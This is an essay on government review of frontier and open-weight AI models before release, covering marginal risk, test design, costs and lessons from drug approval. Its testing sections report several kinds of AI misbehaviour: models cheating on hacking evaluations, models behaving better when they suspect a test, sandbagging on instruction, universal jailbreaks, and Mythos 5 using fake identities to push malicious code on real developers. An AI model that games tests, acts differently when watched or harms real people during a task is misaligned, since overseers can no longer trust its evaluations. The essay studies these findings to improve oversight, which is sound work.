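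### The case for openness, then and now

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an influential case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, because its effects depend on what people use it for. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would therefore deny the public full access to the best models. The companies and governments that kept full access would then have enormous power over everyone else, which Howard considered the greater danger. A statement organised by Mozilla later that year called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

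The 2026 letter makes a similar argument about power but emphasizes business more. If only a few companies can get approval, their customers depend on them and have little protection from high prices or a sudden loss of service. The June order against Anthropic supports this point, since no official could have switched off a model that businesses were running on their own machines. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told CNN (*Open vs. closed*, 2026) that companies in sensitive, regulated industries such as finance were especially keen on open models.

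Small developers also object to the cost. If a review costs $3 million in staff time, computing and legal fees, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.03 percent of that revenue on it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend 30 percent. A university laboratory or a group of volunteers may have no revenue at all.

Researchers outside AI companies need open models' weights to study how the models work inside. They also need a model that stays the same so that others can repeat their experiments, and a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. Reviewing only the most capable models would not affect most of this research, but those are the models safety researchers particularly want to study. Developers could give the weights to selected researchers, but they would then be deciding who can scrutinize their work.

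Other opponents believe on principle that code and weights should circulate freely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s when he sued over rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. Whether weights count as speech is a question for the courts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the government eventually gave up its restrictions on encryption, which went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The comparison slightly overstates the case for open weights, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws is about as useful to a thief as to an engineer.

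When Howard wrote in 2023, the models anyone could download were far weaker than the best closed ones, but now they are only months behind. Chinese developers make many of the most popular ones. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on its platform over the past year, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. An American law can no longer decide whether the public has capable open models, which weakens both Howard's fear of a monopoly and the case for a law. But the models are now good enough at hacking that the dangers he thought speculative are much easier to take seriously.

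### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people can already do. For example, a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus adds little if a library book explains it equally well. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess marginal risk. An assessor names a specific threat, works out how much harm people could do without the open model and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence that the model makes things worse. Finally, the assessor asks how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions. Many earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps.

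Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals, and 50 succeed with the open-weight models already available. A new open-weight model that is no better at hacking would leave the number at about 50, so blocking it would protect almost nobody, even if 50 break-ins a year is already far too many. But the comparison also has to account for how easily criminals can run the model. If the new model is equally skilled but runs on a cheap laptop, more criminals might use it. At 1,500 attempts and the same success rate, there would be 75 break-ins.

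If the new model is better than anything people can download, and 80 of the original 1,000 attempts succeed, its marginal risk is 30 break-ins a year. Offering the same model only as a hosted service, with safeguards that stopped 90 percent of the additional break-ins, would reduce this to 3 a year, or to fewer than one in total if the developer noticed the problem and withdrew the model after a month.

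A closed model is the wrong baseline for an open release. Criminals can do things with a model's weights that they can't do with a hosted model, so an open model can add a lot of danger even if it is no more capable than a closed one. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the comparison with other open models was therefore more reassuring than the comparison with o3.

Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline would stop danger from building up over many hosted models, but this rule needs an exception for open weights. A model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download should pass, even if it is more dangerous than an older baseline, because blocking it would not remove the earlier model from circulation.

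Marginal risk can even be negative. If hospitals used the new model to find and repair their own flaws, perhaps only 40 attempts would succeed, fewer than before its release. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by bombarding software with unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became mainly a tool for defenders. This is good evidence that free access to a dangerous ability can turn out well. But Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that for a period in the internet's early years, teenagers could bring down major websites.

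### Checking before an irreversible step

Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered the July letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wanted compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with a complete exemption for less capable ones. He thought open weights might be riskier, partly because nobody can withdraw them after release.

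This is the best argument for reviewing open-weight models first. If the hospitals in the example took three years to fix the flaws that the better model exploits, the open release would lead to about 90 additional break-ins. A test that caught the problem before release could prevent all of them. The same test would prevent less than one break-in from the hosted version, because the company would switch the model off within a month anyway. The developer might have to wait equally long in both cases.

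Supporters of open models object that delaying releases hurts people under attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, closed AI tools refused to help with parts of the investigation because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the break-in. The incident is a strong argument against banning open models but a much weaker one against testing them, since GLM 5.2 was already available and a review of the next model would not have removed it. Closed developers could also help by verifying security teams in advance and loosening safeguards for them.

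Amodei doubts that openness generally favours defenders, especially in biology. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver even in the best case. The history of fuzzers doesn't resolve this worry, because a software company can sometimes release a patch in days.

Free open-weight models compete with the ones Anthropic sells, so Amodei has an interest in slowing them down. But the tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic too. A larger weakness is that his plan, as he admits, would need other countries to take part, including China. American review can stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model, but a foreign developer could still publish a similar one.

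### Does review protect the big companies?

Secrecy around the voluntary framework strengthened suspicion that review would protect large companies from competition. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture. Groups as different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity signed the letter.

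The exclusion was partial. Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) reports that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August 4 briefing, as did Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open-weight models. The framework officials described there also favours open-source developers in one respect. According to Axios, it covers only closed models and states that nothing in it should restrict open models once their developers have released them.

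Under the framework, the government asks the leading closed developers to go through a review and asks nothing of their open-weight competitors. Its interventions in June also applied to Anthropic and OpenAI. During 2026, American review seems to have delayed the incumbents more than it delayed anyone trying to catch up with them.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports a fear that customers will turn to closed models because the government has approved them. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. If a hospital's purchasing rules required a reviewed model, an open-weight developer might have no way to qualify. The government could fix much of this by publishing its review framework and letting any developer apply.

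A review that the industry helps to run would be a more serious threat to small developers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Large closed developers could then write standards that suit their own products, such as compulsory account monitoring, which no open-weight model could meet.

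The administration seems to have left out open models partly for economic reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said it wanted to support American open-source AI. As a safety policy, the exemption is backwards, because it leaves out the models that nobody can recall. Officials can download any open-weight model and test it after release, but by then hospitals and banks have lost their head start on attackers.

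### Resilience instead of approval

On July 27, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had played a part in the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for computer security. The alliance asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (Help Net Security, 2026) counted 27 founding members, and Nvidia's list has since grown to more than 100. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing.

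Some of its work could make review cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine describes Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that Nvidia released on December 1 with Microsoft and other members. Developers can use it to find a model's weaknesses, train the model to reduce them and measure the result. The tools would help a small company that can't afford its own testing team. However, anyone with the model's weights could undo the extra training.

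Nvidia's motives are partly commercial. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights, and that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The alliance is hardly a movement of small developers, though Nvidia's evidence about the July break-in may still be right.

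Some academics want to shift attention from the models to the potential targets of misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society has to be able to withstand their misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides such measures into those that avoid, defend against and remedy harm. If hospitals face cyberattacks, for example, the threat of prison may deter some attackers, repaired software keeps others out, and backups let a hospital recover from attacks that succeed.

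In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether the attacker's model is open or closed, American or Chinese. Control over releases is a single barrier that one cheaper way to train models could break.

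But resilience depends on thousands of organisations doing their part, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government isn't known for the coordination this requires. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* consulted more than 50 experts, who couldn't agree on a definition. That makes it hard to judge whether spending on resilience is working, and the OpenAI Foundation alone has committed $25 billion. Meanwhile, the number of targets is growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

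Building resilience takes time, and a review before release can provide some. A utility that learns of a flaw 30 days before the public gets the model can repair it first. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they consider voluntary testing a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time to prepare. They object mainly to government power to approve releases, because it restricts toolmakers for what criminals might do and because they expect it to keep growing. They ask its supporters to specify where it would stop, a reasonable demand that a law could meet with narrow thresholds.

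### Thresholds and exemptions

Congress could let the government require approval for open-weight models only when they are clearly better at helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons than anything people can already download. Developers of other models would run a published test and release the model if its score was low enough. Most universities and start-ups would never need a full review. The government should pay for the reviews of the few that do, which would answer much of the objection about cost.

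An exemption from review based only on a company's size would be less safe than one based on its model's capabilities. Small developers can build strong models cheaply by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and such a model could endanger a hospital as much as one from a large company.

People who adapt someone else's model, such as the five-person start-up that S. 2938 could cover, need a different exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that uses 10<sup>23</sup> operations to adapt a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> is well below that threshold, at 0.1 percent. Someone who removes the model's safeguards for $200 would also fall below it, so reviewers of the original model have to assume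 that someone will remove them.

Congress should not give open-weight models a blanket exemption. If it made review mandatory but kept the voluntary framework's exclusion of open weights, a company in a hurry could avoid review by publishing its weights. This would give companies an incentive to choose the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

Staged release is a better compromise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which found no common standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly, proposes tiers of access that depend on a model's assessed risk and demonstrated safety. A developer might begin with a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers and security teams, and publish them a few months later if they found nothing alarming. The middle stage is the hardest to control. When Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, somebody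 leaked the weights online about a week later. For the most dangerous models, researchers may have to work on computers that the developer or the government controls.

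## Can a review before release find the dangers that matter?

Every proposal for review, including staged release, assumes that testers can recognise a dangerous model in the time they have. Government testers have become good at showing what a model can do, but they are much less able to show what it can't do or how it will behave when nobody is testing it.

### One review from start to finish

To review a model, testers need access to it as a customer would use it and to a version with its safeguards switched off. It also helps if the developer explains how the product works. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company had given the team early access so that it could learn how the system fitted together.

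The testers then choose their tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, describes the main kinds of test. Automatically graded questions are quick and inexpensive to run. Longer tasks, such as writing instructions for a laboratory experiment or attacking a simulated company network, are harder to build but closer to what a criminal would do.

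Governments need tests whose questions are kept out of training data, because a model trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants. Scale AI worked with CAISI on a private set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best of about 30 models got roughly 67 percent right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially harmful.

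A high score is worrying only if the model helps people do something they couldn't do before. UK AISI therefore asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. If 20 of 100 people would succeed with the internet alone, about 54 would succeed with a model. They would still have to carry out the laboratory work, which takes a separate skill.

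Testing with the safeguards off shows what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got around the safeguards. The testers then switch the safeguards on and try to get past them. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but this took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The time taken is the most useful part of the result, so a review should report it along with the failures.

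Finally, the testers report to the company, which decides what to fix. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI presents this as a case of testers finding problems and the company resolving them. The case is good evidence that government testers can improve a product, though CAISI did this part of the work on the version already on sale.

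Fixes can also carry over to later models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked.

### What fits into 30 days

CAISI's work on Chinese models gives some idea of how quickly a prepared team can assess a model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. The 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), concludes that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

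The two governments' testers were even quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. The testers found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder reported that on a harder set of 41 tasks, the model never achieved a full exploit, while leading American models did so in 20. Neither government could have stopped Moonshot, but an American agency with approval power would have had useful findings before the weights came out.

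A 30-day review is long enough to run existing tests but too short to invent tests for a new kind of danger. UK AISI's hardest simulated network took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work would also be hard to finish in a month.

Testers also need time to learn how to use a new model well. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, and the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The same work would take up almost half of a 30-day review.

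### The Zero Energy test

The most striking public result so far is in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation. The institute then built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. They gave it stronger defences and didn't deliberately include a way in.

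The testers told the models to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division and gave them no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools.

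The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which leaves little doubt that it has the ability under these conditions. At 95 percent confidence, its true success rate is at least 78 percent. It is harder to tell how much the conditions helped.

- The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help. This matters less for stolen weights or for open-weight models that catch up, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects during 2027.
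- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives a good team plenty of time to notice.
- An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. They still had no passwords. A real attacker would need to get that far before the result applied.
- The network was small, used no cloud services and had one important Windows protection turned off. Most companies' networks look quite different, and many are less well defended.

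In a post quoted by Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. The danger may also be greater than the test showed, because the institute did not measure what a skilled human could do with the model.

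The testers used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They published their results two weeks after the model went on sale, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI responded that it sold the model with stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests and required extra checks for wider access. Those measures may have been enough, but no public evidence shows that the British result changed the release, and Britain's voluntary system did not require any change.

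### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a model attacks a simulated network 12 times and fails every time. At 95 percent confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, testers would need 299 failures in a row. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, those attempts would be cheap, at about $50,000 in total, but they would take 192 days on one copy of the network, or about 19 days on ten. A well-equipped agency could run that many attempts for a few important tests, but not for every danger it can think of.

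Even 299 failures would only be evidence about the model with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. Later training can also change the result. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's earlier simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Two equally good versions could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed, so a reviewer who had cleared the first version would have had to review the model again.

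Experts are also bad at guessing how long a test will stay hard. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try.

A sensible company therefore treats an uncertain result as a possible danger. In August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical, its highest level of hacking ability, for its forthcoming Astra model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Regulators could adopt the same rule and ask for stronger safeguards when testers can't tell whether a model is dangerous.

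Test scores can be too high as well as too low. UK AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the testing software. All five cheated, in anywhere from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. To catch cheating, testers have to read what the model did step by step, not just record whether it got the answer.

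### Models that recognise a test

Many of the worst fears about AI concern what a model chooses to do, which is hard to test because models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. UK AISI noted this in December 2025, and newer models seem to do it more often.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In an extreme example, a model suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 test runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the other 100. Testers would see it misbehave in five of the 1,000 runs, or 0.5 percent. If it never suspected a test during customers' ordinary work, the rate after release would be 5 percent, 10 times higher.

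Nobody knows how close this is to the truth, because a model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the company's investigators judged that recognising a test had shaped a real choice by the model, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a regulator would most want to know whether the behaviour got better or worse.

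The same uncertainty applies to an incident in July, when UK AISI's own testing went wrong. The institute had deliberately given models internet access during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model invented false identities and pressed a real software developer to accept malicious code, which the developer refused to do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert and found no resulting harm. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

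Mythos 5 often concluded in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that makes this mistake outside a test is dangerous to real people.

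Newer models behaved better in the recreated tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. If the two organisations with the best access can't agree, a reviewer with 30 days probably couldn't settle the question.

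Tests of ability suffer less when a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model can't break into Zero Energy by accident, so a success shows ability whether or not the model suspected a test. A failure is less reliable evidence of inability, because the model could have done badly on purpose. UK AISI found that models can do this when told to, but by December 2025 it had not seen one do it unprompted.

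### Models that stay inside the company

A review required only for release doesn't cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short in the company's own alignment tests. A rule that applied only at release would not have required OpenAI to show that model to anyone outside the company.

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no customer involved. A strict review could make the problem a little worse, because a company that expects a model to fail has a reason to keep it unreleased and use it for its own research. The most worrying models would then be the ones officials know least about.

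So far, the government has offered only advice. In October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, confirm that a model is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government, most of which a responsible developer would do anyway.

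### Who would do the work

CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) If developers keep releasing models at this spring's rate of six every three months, spending the whole budget on reviews would provide roughly $400,000 per model and leave nothing for building new tests. The House discussion draft from June would have authorised ten times CAISI's current budget.

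The main expense in a test like this is the people who design it, notice the error in the setup and work out what the result means, rather than the computing. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price. CAISI has been losing these people. It hired a director in April who was gone within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency has been filling in. It has also stopped publishing its assessments, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

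The NSA has more hackers and the necessary security clearances, but it both sets the classified threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on developers' money. This would be a cheap improvement. It would help most with hacking, the only ability the executive order covers. Reviewing models for biological dangers would need other experts.

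Most other governments are further behind. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found most of them weaker on technical evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent of them had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Britain is the exception. UK AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security, but it also had to make what amounted to an apology after an exercise got out of hand.

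### Reviewing earlier and for longer

Some of these problems would be smaller if the review started sooner. Belfield suggests that companies notify the government before a large training run and later submit a risk assessment that independent experts could check. Officials can't test a model before it exists, and predictions of its abilities are unreliable, but they could check whether the company can contain the model and protect its weights. Such a check might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

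Continuous access would help more. Testers would get each frontier model when its developer first used it internally and keep their access after release. They could repeat the important tests whenever the developer retrained the model or gave it better tools. They would also have months to study the model's behaviour. UK AISI already tests some models both before and after release, but only because developers allow it.

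Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could notice a badly isolated test or a warning that managers ignored. They could also watch how a model behaves during the company's ordinary work, when it has less reason to suspect a test. But the companies can limit the evaluators' access and ignore their findings, as the Associated Press notes. Congress would have to guarantee access by law, and the agency should rotate its examiners so that they don't start to think like employees.

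Requiring a safety case would shift the job of explaining to the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and operators of nuclear power plants already have to write them. A developer might argue that its model can't break into a well-defended network, that if it can, safeguards will stop customers from using the ability, and that if the safeguards fail, staff will notice and close the account. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the Zero Energy result badly weakens the claim that the model can't break in, and UK AISI's record of jailbreaks is a reason to doubt the safeguards. Most of the argument would then depend on monitoring, so testers would know to spend their 30 days on that.

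A safety case risks becoming a long, persuasive document that nobody in government can challenge. It also can't make up for weak evidence, and evidence about behaviour will stay weak as long as models can detect that they are being tested. Giving testers continuous access from a model's first internal use therefore seems the most valuable of these changes, with a safety case at release to organise what they have learned.

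### How to tell whether review works

The obvious way to judge a review is to compare how many serious problems testers find before release with how many turn up later. If testers find eight in a year's models and outsiders find two more within six months of release, the review caught 80 percent of the known problems. The Fable 5 episode would count against the review, because Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards of a model that government testers had already examined.

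That measure misses flaws nobody has found yet, but two teams can estimate how many there are by testing separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easiest to spot. The American and British testers worked together on Kimi K3, but they could try this method by testing a model separately.

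A developer could also plant flaws in copies of its model without telling the testers what they are. If the testers regularly missed these flaws, an agency's approval would mean very little. The case for giving the testers' findings legal force would be much stronger if they found nearly all of the flaws, including some that affected the model's behaviour and not just its ability.

Outsiders can't currently make any of these calculations for the American review. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman called OpenAI's experience of the review "productive". A yearly count of the models tested, the problems found and the fixes made would show whether he was right without revealing how to attack anything.

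## What delay costs, and whether it helps China

While testers examine a model, most of the public can't use it. That loss is worth accepting if the review is likely enough to prevent something much worse, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how likely that has to be.

### The break-even chance

A delay pays when

p × H × s > B × d

Here p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if its developer released it without a review, H is the harm from that disaster, and s is the share of that harm the review would prevent. B is the benefit the public loses for each day of waiting, and d is the number of days.

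If a model is worth $50 million a day to the public, a 30-day review costs the public $1.5 billion. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the review would prevent half of that loss, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above $1.5 billion ÷ $50 billion, or 3 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, but $50 million a day is plausible for a leading model. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026, and the payments company Ramp found that Fable 5 accounted for 11 percent of American companies' spending on Anthropic's tools, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv. If customers elsewhere spent the same share on it, Fable 5 brought in about $20 million a day. Customers presumably get more value from a model than they pay for it, but they keep their older models during a delay, so they lose only the improvement.

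| Illustrative case | Cost of waiting | Harm prevented if disaster would have struck | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, review prevents half the harm | $1.5 billion | $50 billion | 3% |
| 90 days, review prevents half | $4.5 billion | $50 billion | 9% |
| 30 days, review prevents a tenth | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | 15% |
| 90 days, review prevents a tenth | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | 45% |
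| 30 days, review prevents half, four-fifths of the benefits merely postponed | $0.3 billion | $50 billion | 0.6% |
| 30 days, review prevents half of a $1 trillion disaster | $1.5 billion | $500 billion | 0.3% |

A longer review may catch more, but extending it from 30 days to 90 costs another $3 billion. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the extra 60 days must raise the share of harm prevented by 30 percentage points to cover that cost. If the chance is 3 percent, they can't cover it even if the longer review prevented all the harm.

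Delaying a model's release by a month only postpones many of its benefits. A bank that wants to use the model to rewrite old software can finish the job a month later. Other benefits are lost, such as preventing a break-in to a hospital's computers during that month. Giving defenders early access, as the American framework does, reduces these losses.

Nobody knows the chance that a frontier model will cause a $100 billion disaster, but 3 percent is probably too high for the average one. At that rate, a hundred releases would have about a 95 percent chance of causing at least one such disaster, and no model has caused one yet. This record is weak evidence that the newest models are safe, because they are much better at hacking than those of two or three years ago. But it does suggest that making every frontier model wait 30 days would cost more than it saved.

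Screening models first makes more sense. At this spring's rate, developers release about 24 frontier models a year. A 30-day wait for each would cost $36 billion on the numbers above. If a two-day test cleared 20 and only four had the full review, the cost would fall to $8 billion, and the public would lose little protection as long as the test picked out the four that needed full review.

### What drug approval can teach

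People on both sides cite drug approval. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Patients may die waiting for a good drug, or die from a bad one the agency approved.

Serious evidence suggests that slow drug approval leads to deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Dale Gieringer, in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), estimated that FDA delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra caution prevented no more than about 10,000. The range is so wide partly because nobody can observe who would have survived if a drug had been on sale.

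A better study measured the effect of faster reviews. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Even on the least favourable figures, patients gained two and a half times as many years as they lost.

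Fast reviews have also gone wrong. The FDA gave the painkiller Vioxx a priority review and approved it in 1999. Merck withdrew it five years later, and David Graham and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* (2005) that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A slower review might not have helped much, because the approval trials were too small and short to reveal the danger clearly. AI testers face a similar problem with dangers that appear only once a model is widely used.

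Deadlines seem to do more harm than speed does. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three co-authors found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that FDA drug approvals pile up just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 treatments that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems were nearly twice as frequent among those approved close to a deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days. The quick reviews may have involved drugs with clearer evidence. Still, the two findings suggest that the problem is reviewers running out of time rather than finishing early.

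This supports the worry about a last-minute rush under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and is another reason to start a review while the developer is still using the model only internally.

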